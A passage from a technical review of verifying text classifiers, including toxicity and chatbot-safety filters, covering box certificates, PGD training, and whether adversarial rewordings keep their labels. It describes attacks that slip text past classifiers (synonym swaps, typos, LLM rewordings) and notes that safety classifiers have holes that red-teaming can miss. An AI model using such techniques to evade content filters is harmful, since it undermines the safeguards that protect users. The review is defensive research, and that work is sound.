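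Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around a whole category of harm, rather than one box around the versions of a single sentence. They ran 10,000 toxic exchanges through each classifier and collected the vectors that enter its last layer. One kind of region was a single rotated box around all of these vectors. For another, they used a clustering program to find dense groups and drew a box around each.

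#### A proof without a verifier

Verifying only the last layer makes the proof very simple. That layer computes

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), with z = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>d</sub>x<sub>d</sub> + b

and the classifier labels a text harmful if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The score rises whenever z rises, so the lowest score in a box is at the point with the lowest z. Each term of z depends on one input, so that point has

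x<sub>i</sub> = lower limit, if w<sub>i</sub> is positive or zero; x<sub>i</sub> = upper limit, if w<sub>i</sub> is negative

If the score at this corner exceeds τ, it exceeds τ throughout the box. In the earlier PGD example, where z was 2x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>, the signs of the two weights show that this corner has the lowest x<sub>1</sub> and the highest x<sub>2</sub>, so no search is needed. The score there is 0.475, so the box fails if τ is 0.5.

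This calculation is exact and takes one pass through the weights, even for a classifier with 8 billion parameters. It covers less than a safeNLP certificate, because the network after the encoder in safeNLP also has a hidden layer.

#### Why every set of boxes failed

Both kinds of boxes failed for all three classifiers. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the classifiers have safety holes that red-teaming can miss. But the single boxes were certain to fail, because a box that contains a misclassified example cannot pass, and some of the 10,000 toxic exchanges that defined the boxes scored below the threshold. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, against thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. Running the classifiers on those exchanges would have revealed the same mistakes.

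The clustered boxes could have been more informative, because a clustering program can leave out isolated examples. But Kezins and colleagues report only one result for each set of boxes, and a set with one failing box would presumably get the same result as a set in which every box fails. The share of boxes that pass would distinguish these cases. The results of Casadio and colleagues suggest that this share would be low, since their boxes around large groups of sentences almost never passed either.

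The boxes also missed much of the harmful text they should represent. Kezins and colleagues drew boxes from 9,900 toxic exchanges and checked whether 100 new ones fell inside. For GPT-2, the single box contained 83% of the new exchanges, but also many harmless texts. For Llama, it contained only 23%, which the researchers attribute to harmful text being spread over a wide area.

Much of the loss would occur with almost any data in so many dimensions. A new value falls outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones by chance about once in 5,000 cases. Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers, and only about 44% of new vectors would stay within the box in every dimension if these numbers varied independently. For the 768 numbers of the standard GPT-2, the same calculation gives 86%, close to the measured 83%.

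#### Estimates from bell curves

Kezins and colleagues also tried a probabilistic method. They described the toxic vectors with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of bell-shaped clouds. Because z is a weighted sum of the inputs, it follows an ordinary bell curve for each cloud, and a formula gives the share of the curve above the threshold:

share caught = Σ<sub>c</sub> π<sub>c</sub> · P(Z<sub>c</sub> > ln(τ / (1 − τ)))

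Here π<sub>c</sub> is the weight of cloud c and Z<sub>c</sub> is the value of z for a random point in it. The table compares this estimate with the share of 100 toxic test exchanges that each classifier caught at the same threshold.

| Classifier | Threshold | Test exchanges caught | Estimate from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100% | 80% |

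GPT-2 ranks first and BERT last under the mixture, but Llama is well ahead on the test exchanges. The test is small, and Kezins and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same exchanges, so its figures make the models look somewhat better than they are. The mixture may also be inaccurate for Llama, because they had too few examples to estimate how all the inputs vary together. They instead treated the inputs within each cloud as independent, which can make the bell curve for z too wide or too narrow.

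They call the estimates probabilistic certificates, but unlike randomised smoothing, the method has no stated margin of error. The estimates also hold only if harmful text follows the fitted curves. Counting how many of the 10,000 toxic exchanges score above the threshold would give a similar estimate without that assumption.

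## What augmentation and adversarial training do to verifiability

A verifier's success depends on how the network was trained as well as on the region. Researchers had often used adversarial training to make text classifiers easier to verify, but why it helped was unclear. Casadio and colleagues considered three explanations. Extra examples might improve the boundary between the labels, in which case data augmentation would work as well. The benefit might come from searching for harmful points, in which case PGD in ordinary epsilon-cubes would be enough. Or the network might need to train on regions shaped by real rewordings.

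### Four ways to train one network

To separate these explanations, they trained the same small network on sentence embeddings in four ways: on the original sentences alone, with augmentation, with PGD in cubes (ε = 0.05), and with PGD in semantic regions. The semantic regions were boxes around versions of a sentence made by changing letters, changing words or rewording it with Polyjuice. They used word changes only on the robot questions and Polyjuice only on the medical ones.

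Augmentation added the altered sentences themselves to the training sets, five or six for each positive sentence and none for the negative ones. The augmented sets therefore had about six or seven positive examples for every negative one.

PGD needed one change to work in the boxes. A cube is equally wide in every dimension, so one step size suits them all. A box might be 1 wide in one dimension and 0.02 wide in another. A step of 0.1 would then jump across the narrow dimension and land on an edge every time, while a step of 0.002 would need 500 moves to cross the wide one. Casadio and colleagues replaced the single step size with a list γ that has one entry per dimension:

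x(t+1) = proj<sub>box</sub>[ x(t) + γ ⊙ sign(gradient of the loss at x(t)) ]

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each entry of γ by the matching sign. For example, with steps of a tenth of each width, the search would move 0.1 in the first dimension and 0.002 in the second.

### What the verifiers could prove

The first table gives verifiability for the medical questions, with the accuracy of each network on ordinary test sentences.

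| Training | Character boxes, ERAN | Character boxes, Marabou | Polyjuice boxes, ERAN | Polyjuice boxes, Marabou | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 39.71% | 64.03% | 50.09% | 61.57% | 94.49% |
| Augmentation, characters | 7.59% | 37.05% | 26.97% | 49.65% | 93.46% |
| Augmentation, Polyjuice | 10.31% | 39.00% | 28.59% | 38.22% | 93.19% |
| PGD in cubes | 51.60% | 79.32% | 59.76% | 66.22% | 95.04% |
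| PGD in character boxes | 50.12% | 77.59% | 55.44% | 76.58% | 95.09% |
| PGD in Polyjuice boxes | 47.11% | 81.94% | 57.36% | 82.24% | 93.49% |

The augmented networks are almost as accurate as the others, but far fewer of their boxes can be verified. The second table gives the same results for the robot questions.

| Training | Character boxes, ERAN | Character boxes, Marabou | Word boxes, ERAN | Word boxes, Marabou | Test accuracy |
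|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.87% | 4.88% | 1.80% | 11.69% | 93.57% |
| Augmentation, characters | 0.00% | 8.49% | 0.24% | 13.90% | 93.20% |
| Augmentation, words | 0.00% | 3.87% | 0.24% | 11.30% | 94.59% |
| PGD in cubes | 4.18% | 21.99% | 10.16% | 41.93% | 92.24% |
| PGD in character boxes | 4.43% | 30.41% | 8.97% | 41.93% | 92.51% |
| PGD in word boxes | 4.05% | 25.82% | 10.75% | 45.12% | 92.37% |

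Casadio and colleagues draw two conclusions: that augmentation lowers verifiability, and that PGD in semantic regions generally raises it most.

#### Does augmentation lower verifiability?

It clearly did on the medical data, with both verifiers. On the robot data, the answer depends on the verifier. Character augmentation reduced ERAN's already low success rate, but Marabou verified more boxes for all seven kinds of semantic box that Casadio and colleagues tried. Word augmentation made little difference with Marabou.

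ERAN is incomplete, so it can fail to verify a box because its bounds are loose. Character augmentation probably made the robot network classify every point correctly in more boxes but also made its outputs harder to bound. Marabou's results are better evidence about the network itself, but they aren't conclusive because Marabou can also leave boxes undecided.

#### Do semantic regions train best?

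On the robot data, with both verifiers, the network trained in character boxes did best on character boxes, and the one trained in word boxes did best on word boxes. On the medical data, cube training did best on every kind of box with ERAN, and with Marabou it still did better on character boxes than training in those same boxes. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that no single region did best in every case.

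Most of the improvement seems to come from PGD itself. On the medical character boxes, cube training raised Marabou's success rate by 15 points, and the best semantic region added fewer than 3 more. On the robot word boxes, cube training added 30 points and the best semantic region another 3. The Polyjuice boxes are the exception, where cube training added 5 points and training in the boxes themselves added another 16.

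Some of those 16 points may reflect proofs that Marabou did not finish. It verified 6 points less than α,β-CROWN on the network trained in Polyjuice boxes, and it may have missed more on the cube-trained network, where its lead over ERAN was unusually small. This is a guess, because Casadio and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN only on the Polyjuice network. They trained each network five times but report the spread only for accuracy, so differences of two or three points in verifiability are hard to interpret.

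The comparison also favours semantic training because the verifiers checked the boxes in which the networks had trained. On the robot data, training in character boxes raised Marabou's success rate on word boxes from 11.69% to 41.93%, but those boxes surrounded the same original sentences. Verifying boxes around new sentences would show whether the benefit extends beyond the training set.

#### Regions too large to train on

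PGD did not help with very large regions. Casadio and colleagues also trained networks in boxes around whole clusters of positive sentences. With 50 clusters, ERAN verified none of the boxes for either dataset after any of these kinds of training. With 250 clusters of medical questions, ERAN's best result was 6.00%, up from 4.08%. For the robot data, training in cubes with an ε of 0.005 raised ERAN's success rate on those cubes from 88.67% to 98.22%, but the cubes contain hardly any perturbed sentences.

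A large box may be impossible to verify because, even after it is trimmed to exclude a negative sentence, it can still contain rewordings of that sentence. A network that labels those rewordings correctly must then fail the test.

### Why correct copies are not enough

A network can label every altered copy of a sentence correctly and still be wrong somewhere between them. Suppose the region is the interval from 0 to 1, two versions of a positive sentence lie at its ends, and the network's margin is

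margin = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.1

The margin is 0.4 at both ends, so the network classifies both versions correctly. At x = 0.5 the margin is −0.1, so the network misclassifies that point and no verifier can certify the region. Augmentation adds loss only at the two ends, and that loss can become very small while the dip in the middle remains. PGD starting at 0 with a step of 0.25 moves to 0.25 and then to 0.5, because the loss rises in that direction. Training on that last point raises the margin where it is lowest.

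Real boxes leave much more room for such dips. A box in 30 dimensions has 2<sup>30</sup> corners, about a billion, while character augmentation supplies six points, counting the original. Those points set the limits of the box, but none of them has to lie at a corner.

This explains why augmentation might fail to help, but not why it made the medical network so much harder to verify. The extra positive examples should have pushed the boundary away from positive sentences. The network may have fitted the enlarged training set too closely and learned a more irregular boundary. With character augmentation, training accuracy rose from 96.32% to 99.08%, while test accuracy fell by a point. However, the training figure may be inflated if it includes the many easy positive copies.

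Longer training is another possible explanation. Five copies of each positive sentence make the medical training set about 3.4 times as large, so the same number of passes would involve about 3.4 times as many updates. Training a network on unaltered duplicates, as Khan and P did in their study of character noise, would separate the effect of the altered text from that of the extra updates. Casadio and colleagues didn't run this control or measure where the boundary lay between the copies, so both explanations are untested.

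There is better evidence that correct answers at sampled points are a poor guide to the worst point. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) extended PGD training to other kinds of box and to requirements other than a correct label. One experiment with images of handwritten digits required that no output change by more than 0.05 when each pixel changed by up to 0.3. After ordinary training, the network met this requirement at 85.64% of randomly chosen points but at only 0.49% of the points that PGD found.

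Flinkow and colleagues then trained the network at the points PGD found, with a penalty for breaking the requirement. The network now met the requirement at 98.08% of random points and 92.38% of PGD's points, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.30% to 96.96%. A small network for steering a gliding drone showed the same pattern. It was supposed to pitch the drone down whenever the drone was far above its path, but did so at only 34.38% of PGD's points, compared with 96.88% of random points. Training raised the figure for PGD's points to 98.44% but nearly doubled the network's average error in ordinary flight.

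These experiments didn't use text, augmentation or a verifier. PGD can miss violations, so the share of regions a verifier could certify may be lower than these figures.

### More recall, less precision

All the boxes in the comparison surround positive sentences, so a network that classified every input as positive would score 100% for verifiability and be useless. Higher verifiability is therefore an improvement only if the network still classifies negative sentences correctly. PGD in positive boxes could easily reduce accuracy on negative sentences, because the training penalises missed positives throughout each box but penalises false positives only at the original negative sentences.

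Two measures separate these errors. Precision is the share of messages labelled positive that really are positive. Recall is the share of positive messages that the network labels positive. (A footnote in the paper by Casadio and colleagues swaps the two definitions, but their discussion uses the standard ones.)

They report both measures for another set of networks, trained with PGD in boxes around letter changes, word changes and Vicuna's rewordings combined. The perturbed test sentences contain the same three kinds of change.

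| Test sentences and encoder | Precision, plain | Precision, PGD | Recall, plain | Recall, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, ordinary, Sentence-BERT | 95.68% | 84.97% | 91.29% | 98.63% |
| Robot, perturbed, Sentence-BERT | 94.77% | 81.25% | 71.86% | 94.66% |
| Medical, ordinary, Sentence-BERT | 95.23% | 93.35% | 93.25% | 97.36% |
| Medical, perturbed, Sentence-BERT | 95.20% | 92.38% | 89.64% | 95.17% |
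| Robot, ordinary, larger GPT-based encoder | 96.74% | 60.18% | 87.29% | 99.80% |

On perturbed robot questions, the plain network missed 28% of the positives and the PGD-trained network about 5%. That is a large benefit for a filter that must catch every such question. However, with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, the figures for ordinary robot questions imply that PGD training raised the share of negative sentences labelled positive from about 4% to 17%.

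Most messages to a real chatbot would be negative. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 messages asked whether the user was talking to a machine, the plain network would catch 91 and raise about 400 false alarms. The PGD-trained network would catch 99 and raise about 1,700. The real number of false alarms might be lower, because some of the dataset's negative sentences, such as "Are you a liar", closely resemble the positive ones. A false alarm does less harm than a missed question, but a chatbot that gave a fixed reply to about one in six messages would irritate users.

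On the medical data, recall rose and precision fell by only two or three points. With the larger GPT-based encoder (2.7 billion parameters), the robot network labelled about two-thirds of the negative sentences positive, by the same calculation. Despite this strong bias towards the positive label, Marabou verified only 11.63% of the network's boxes, up from 0.35%. The percentage stayed low because the boxes for this encoder were vastly larger in volume.

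The networks in the main comparison probably lost less precision. Their accuracy on ordinary robot questions was about one point below the plain network's, while the figures for the network trained on mixed boxes imply a loss of about three points. Verifying some boxes around negative sentences as well would expose the bias directly, because a network that predicted "positive" too readily would fail them.

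### Evidence from other experiments

Earlier tests on text gave similar results for adversarial training but better ones for augmentation. Huang and colleagues checked every allowed version of each sentence and found that both methods helped. Their augmentation drew random versions of sentences with every label, so it did not favour one label. They also checked only real sentences, and a network could improve on those while getting worse in the space between them, which a verifier must also cover.

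A more recent comparison on images supports the view that PGD training makes networks easier to verify. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) trained small networks on colour photographs and tried to verify cubes around 512 test images at each cube size, ε. At ε = 0.004, they verified 13% after ordinary training, 80% after PGD training and 10% after training on IBP's bound. At ε = 0.008, the figures were 0%, 58% and 0%.

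The gap between PGD and ordinary training is too large to dismiss, but the comparison with IBP is unfair because Deshmukh and colleagues trained the PGD network for perturbations four times as large as those used for the IBP network. Their results for handwritten digits, where IBP did better, have a more serious problem. The share of verified cubes for the IBP network rises from 18% at an ε of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. This is impossible for the same images, because a proof for a cube also covers the smaller cubes inside it. The random choice of test images is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

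Casadio and colleagues did not include training on IBP's bound in their comparison, although it had beaten adversarial training in Huang and colleagues' tests on text. Interval bounds loosen with each layer, so they would loosen little in Casadio and colleagues' network, which has only one hidden layer. Training on the bound might well have produced more certificates than any of the methods they tried.

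## Whether perturbed sentences keep their meaning and label

Nearly every method described so far gives a perturbed sentence the label of its original. When a random deletion turns "the film is not funny" into praise but keeps the label "negative", data augmentation trains the classifier on a wrong label. If an attack makes the same change and the classifier predicts "positive", the test records a failure although the prediction is correct. And if the altered sentence helps to define a region, a verifier can certify that region only if the classifier mislabels the sentence.

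### When a classifier is too robust

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that a correct certificate can guarantee the wrong label when the changes it covers turn one handwritten digit into another. They took a network with certificates for 87% of the test images, covering changes of up to 0.4 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large can turn a 3 into a 5. They altered images within those limits to resemble other digits, then asked people to label them. The network agreed with the people on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand.

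Shrinking the regions helps only partly, because a harmless rewording can lie farther from the original than a negation does. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that finding a distance measure that fixes this is as hard as the classification task itself. If inputs with the same label were always closer together than inputs with different labels, anyone could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

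Training on synonyms can make a text classifier too robust in the same way. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, used SAFER's random synonyms to train BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate of a synonym attack fell from 37% to 11%. They also ran an attack that replaces one word with its antonym and succeeds if the classifier's answer stays the same. Its success rate rose from 57% to 63%, and for RoBERTa from 56% to 67%. Some of these successes are not real errors, because an antonym doesn't always change the right answer, but that applies both before and after training. Chen and colleagues reduced the antonym figure for BERT to 34% by training it to place a sentence near its synonym version and far from its antonym version. This gave up some of the protection against synonyms, with the synonym attack then succeeding 26% of the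 time.

### What people thought of the early attacks

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate whether the changes made by two synonym attacks preserved meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and a genetic attack 2.70, both well below the 4 that the researchers considered acceptable. In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then labelled the review negative, and many readers would do the same.

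TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler, raises the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9, requires a similarity of 0.98 between the original and perturbed sentences, and rejects changes that introduce grammatical errors.

| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
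| Short movie reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Long movie reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |

The limit on word similarity mattered most. Removing it raised the success rate on short reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while replacing the greedy search with a genetic one raised it only to 12.0%. These results suggest that much of TextFooler's success came from changing the meaning. They don't show that BERT resists nearly all valid attacks, because the similarity threshold of 0.9 also excludes many acceptable synonyms. The true success rate of valid attacks is probably between 10.6% and 52.9%.

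Morris and colleagues also added stored attacks to BERT's training set. The 7,382 examples from TextFooler slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while the 825 from TFAdjusted slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack, which contradicts Jin and colleagues' finding that training on TextFooler examples improved robustness.

#### How AdvGLUE filtered its sentences

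Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built the AdvGLUE benchmark from 14 kinds of attack and checked much of the output by hand. Five people labelled each candidate sentence, and the team kept it only if at least four chose its original label. The team rejected about 90% of the attacked sentences overall and attributes this to changed meanings and confused annotators.

Their own breakdown doesn't support that explanation, because automatic filters removed most of the rejected sentences before anyone read them. For word-level attacks on short movie reviews, the filters removed 78% of the sentences, either because they failed to fool two other models or because more than 15% of the words had changed. People then rejected about half of the rest, mostly because they couldn't agree on a label. They agreed on a label different from the original for about a sixth of the sentences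 they saw.

The rejection rate also depended heavily on the attack. Annotators rejected 63% of the TextFooler sentences they saw but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which mostly contained typos. These figures may overstate how often attacks change the label. A sentence whose true label has changed is likely to "fool" every good model, so invalid sentences may have passed the automatic filters more often than valid ones. The annotators' majority vote was also wrong for 5% of ordinary reviews.

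People may notice that a text has been altered without thinking that its label has changed. For example, an insult can be visibly altered and still be an insult. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people identified 60.3% of texts from nine word-based attacks as altered by a computer. That rate matters to an attacker who needs to avoid suspicion, but it doesn't measure whether the texts kept their labels.

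### A check of 290 pairs

Casadio and colleagues checked whether the kinds of perturbation that define their regions preserve a sentence's meaning and label. Two annotators compared 290 altered sentences with their originals, 160 from the robot data and 130 from the medical data. Rules for changing letters or words produced 190 of the altered sentences, and Vicuna reworded the other 100. The annotators rated similarity of meaning from 1 to 4 and grammar from 1 to 3, and decided whether the label was still correct. Each pair of figures below gives the first annotator's judgements, then the second's.

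| Sentences and changes | Label correct | Label wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, rules | 88% / 85% | 1% / 5% | 11% / 10% |
| Robot, Vicuna | 78% / 70% | 20% / 24% | 2% / 6% |
| Medical, rules | 90% / 97.5% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 2.5% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 88% / 74% | 4% / 0% | 8% / 26% |

The rules preserved labels better than Vicuna did, even though they produced worse grammar. Vicuna's rewordings caused problems mainly for the robot questions, where a small change can alter whom the question is about. One original question was whether having emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human". Vicuna changed "you" to "it", so the question was no longer about what the chatbot was. Both annotators rated the two sentences as similar in meaning but thought that the label had changed. Medical questions usually stay medical even when Vicuna rewords them oddly. "Hair loss!" became "Baldness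 is upon thee!", which is still about hair loss but is an unlikely message from a patient.

The annotators often disagreed about individual sentences. Casadio and colleagues measured agreement between the annotators with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical ratings and near 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.29 for labels, 0.43 for grammar, and moderate for meaning. The annotators disagreed about grammar partly because only one of them counted misspellings as errors. The figure for labels is hard to interpret because "correct", "wrong" and "unsure" were coded as 1, 2 and 3, so a disagreement between "correct" and "unsure" counts as larger than one between "correct" and "wrong". The intraclass correlation also tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same. Still, two annotators are too few to settle the doubtful cases. The samples are also small. With 50 Vicuna rewordings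 per dataset, a figure of 78% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

### Recent checks by people and language models

More recent studies use larger groups of human judges, or language models instead. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), 349 people judged whether rewritten personal statements followed realistically from a short summary of the original. Rewrites by people scored lower than the originals, while rewrites by language models did not. The researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, 24% of the total, and none of the models' rewrites. This suggests that newer models can change a text more faithfully than Vicuna did, though a rewritten statement can fit the summary and still lose the detail that determined its label.

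*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests a language model as a judge by comparing its decisions with those of two people on whether 150 attacked texts still meant the same as their originals. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.68 and 0.64 between the model and each person, and 0.63 between the two people. On this task, the model was about as good a judge as a second person.

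Other results are less encouraging. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with 6,442 human-checked samples and found them only slightly better than chance on average. Those judges had a different task, deciding whether a model's answer was harmful, but the result shows that good agreement on ordinary samples may not hold on attacked ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that judges often confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. A judge with that fault would favour Vicuna's smooth rewordings over the rules' clumsy ones, even though the rules preserved more of the labels.

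An attack can also fool the model used to check it. *LBA* (2026), which presents a word-replacement attack, used GPT-4o to check whether five attacks had succeeded only by changing the meaning. The attacks scored between 61% and 66% on short movie reviews, while GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original reviews correctly. The low scores may mean that the attacks often changed the meaning or that they fooled GPT-4o as well, and only human labels could show which.

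### Automatic filters

Regions for thousands of sentences require tens of thousands of perturbations. That is too many for people to check, so Casadio and colleagues also tried filtering them automatically.

#### Similarity of embeddings

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two sentence vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Casadio and colleagues kept a perturbed sentence if its similarity to the original exceeded 0.6. With Sentence-BERT, this kept 99% of the word changes to robot questions, 88% of the letter changes and 67% of Vicuna's rewordings. They acknowledge that the human ratings were much less favourable than these results, and they did not check whether the rejected sentences were the ones whose meaning had changed.

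Embeddings are particularly poor at capturing negation. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about funding gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences gave 0.98, so even the 0.98 threshold of Morris and colleagues might not exclude it. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this negation blindness and notes that the usual definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic.

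The filter is least useful when it relies on the same encoder as the classifier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the encoder places "Are you a robot?" at (1, 0), a misspelled copy at (0.5, 0.9), and "Is it a robot?" at (0.95, 0.2). The cosine similarities to the original are 0.49 for the misspelled copy and 0.98 for the other question, so the filter rejects the harmless typo and keeps the question about something else. A box around the remaining sentences then includes the wrong question and leaves out the typo. The classifier uses the same embeddings, so it is likely to make the same two mistakes, which the filter hides.

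Casadio and colleagues' results fit this pattern. A filter based on Sentence-BERT rejected 12% of the letter changes to robot questions, while filters based on two larger encoders rejected only 2%. Since the annotators thought most rule-based changes left the label unchanged, many of the changes that Sentence-BERT rejected were probably valid typos that it had embedded badly. Filtering with a different encoder would avoid some of the shared errors, but probably not those involving negation.

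#### Word overlap and dictionaries

ROUGE-N counts the sequences of N words that two sentences share. Precision is that count divided by the number of sequences in the altered sentence, and recall is the count divided by the number in the original. "The film is now funny" shares four of its five words with "the film is not funny", so both scores are 0.8 for single words, although the sentences have opposite meanings. "Am I speaking with a person?" shares only "a" with "Are you a robot?", so its precision is 0.17 and its recall is 0.25, although both questions should get the same label. Casadio and colleagues therefore use ROUGE to describe perturbations and don't treat a low score as a fault.

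Based on their ROUGE scores, they suggest that the cosine filter removes rewordings with invented details. But before filtering, the reported overlap is higher for word pairs than for single words, which is almost impossible in ordinary sentences. Those scores probably contain an error, so they support the suggestion only weakly.

A dictionary can catch letter changes that alter a sentence's meaning by turning one word into another. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes attacks on an image generator that turned "bear" into "beer" and "stop" into "shop" by changing one or two letters. Forbidding changes that create a new dictionary word removed such cases, but the attacks still produced a few words missing from the dictionary, such as "smurfs".

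#### Entailment models

An entailment model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Two sentences that each follow from the other should mean the same thing, so a filter can require entailment in both directions. This check is better suited to catching negation than cosine similarity is, because the model's training includes contradictions.

However, the older entailment models made many mistakes on altered text. Chen and colleagues' attack found an antonym that left BERT's answer unchanged for over half of the pairs they tried. In one case, BERT was still 99.5% confident that a sentence about employers implied one about employees. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 91% on a standard entailment test to between 52% and 58% on AdvGLUE's attacked version. Newer language models would probably do better. Even a perfect entailment filter would sometimes reject harmless rewordings, because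 a review can lose a detail without becoming less positive.

### Wrong sentences inside certified regions

Casadio and colleagues measured how much these problems affect their certificates using embedding error, the percentage of regions that contain a sentence of another class. They altered the negative sentences too and checked whether any of the results fell inside certified regions. For the medical data, none of 12,709 did. For the robot data, in the worst case, three of 3,400 regions (0.09%) contained a total of 101 of the 40,270 negative sentences. These included "You a chump", an altered version of "Are you a chump?", and a question from Vicuna about whether feelings would make "it" a machine.

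The worst result came after filtering with the classifier's own encoder, when three regions contained a negative sentence, compared with one without the filter. But the filter also raised verifiability from 15.92% to 21.89%, so there were more certified regions in which to find errors, and the difference could be due to chance.

The percentages also look too low. They are calculated from all 3,400 regions, but the counts of negative sentences found inside regions apparently include only certified regions, because they vary between networks that share the same regions. Dividing by certified regions instead gives 0.4% for three errors among roughly 740 regions. For the network with ordinary training, one error among about 87 is just over 1%.

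A result of zero means only that none of the sentences tried fell inside. The 12,709 medical test sentences are altered versions of about 1,050 originals, all non-medical questions from Reddit. If those originals were a random sample of real non-medical messages, and all versions of each original behaved alike, the true share falling inside could still be as high as 0.3%. Real messages may also differ from the sample, which no such calculation can account for.

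Most seriously, the measure leaves out rewordings of positive sentences. If Vicuna changes a robot question into a question about something else, the new sentence helps define the box and so lies inside it. Casadio and colleagues still count it as positive, so it adds to coverage instead of embedding error. The first annotator judged 20% of Vicuna's robot rewordings to have the wrong label. At that rate, with four independent rewordings per box, 59% of unfiltered boxes would contain at least one mislabelled rewording. The true share is probably lower, because bad rewordings are likely to cluster around certain questions and the annotators often disagreed, but it could be far above 0.09%.

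## Testing certified regions with a varied set of attacks

A certificate is useful only to someone who knows which sentences fall inside the certified region. Casadio and colleagues estimated this with sentences that had probably helped to define the regions, and they assumed that every rewording kept the original sentence's label. A better test would use new attacked sentences whose labels people have checked. This test is only a proposal, but most of its parts already exist.

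### Extending safeNLP

In safeNLP, the competition's text benchmark, each specification contains only numbers. A verifier needs nothing more, but nobody can tell from the numbers which messages a box should cover. An extended benchmark would attach text to the boxes and process it in six steps:

1. Record the source sentence of each box and the altered versions that set its limits.
2. Attack a separate collection of sentences and store the final text of every attempt, including those that failed to fool the classifier.
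3. Ask people whether each attacked sentence still has its original label.
4. Turn each sentence into a vector with the same encoder, reduction to 30 numbers and rotation that produced the boxes.
5. Check whether the vector lies in a box, and whether that box has a certificate.
6. Run the network on the vector and compare its answer with the checked label.

If a box R has limits l<sub>j</sub> and u<sub>j</sub> in dimension j, the check in step 5 is whether

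d(v, R) = Σ<sub>j</sub> max(l<sub>j</sub> − v<sub>j</sub>, 0, v<sub>j</sub> − u<sub>j</sub>)

equals zero for the vector v. Outside the box, d grows with the distance from it, which makes it useful for designing attacks.

ANTONIO already alters sentences, embeds them and draws the boxes. The TextAttack library supplies attacks, and the competition's tools supply certificates. The missing parts are the stored text, new attacks and human labels. Labelling 1,000 sentences would take only about 17 hours of work in total if three people each spent 20 seconds per sentence.

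In step 5, rounding could make a sentence that helped to define a box appear to lie outside it. Some of the vectors that define a box lie exactly on its sides, so this would happen if another computer calculated 0.3000001 where the limit is 0.3. Storing the vectors or fixing the software versions would avoid the problem. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software versions for checking counterexamples.

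### What each result means

The same attack can test different things, depending on where the sentence lands and whether its label has changed.

| Where the vector lies | Label kept | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| In a proved region | The network must be right, and the sentence adds to coverage | The network must be wrong, and the specification has an error |
| In a region without a proof | A wrong answer shows that the region can't be certified | A right answer shows that the region can't be certified |
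| Outside every region | An ordinary test of the network | An ordinary test of the network |

No attack can change the network's classification inside a proved region. Attacked sentences inside the region are useful for measuring how much relevant text it contains and for checking whether it contains text that it should not. Outside the proved regions, the classification is not guaranteed, so attacked sentences test the classifier itself.

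If a box around a question to the chatbot also contains a sentence that should have a different label, such as "Is it a robot?", that sentence may therefore be why the box could not be proved. In that case, the developer should correct the box rather than the network.

If the network gives the negative label to a sentence inside a region certified as positive, something has gone wrong. The verifier may have a bug, rounding may have changed the answer, or the tester may have embedded the sentence with a different version of the encoder.

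#### Counterexamples without sentences

When a verifier refutes a region, the vector it returns may not correspond to any sentence. Kezins and colleagues point out that they cannot turn their vectors back into text.

Attached sentences would help to separate real faults from purely geometric ones. If the network misclassifies a sentence in the same region that has kept its label, the developer has a readable example of the fault. If the network classifies every attached sentence correctly, the fault may affect only vectors that match no text, or the attacks may have missed the sentences it affects. A tester could search further by rewording a sentence to bring its embedding closer to the refuting vector, though this might find nothing.

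#### Attacking before proving

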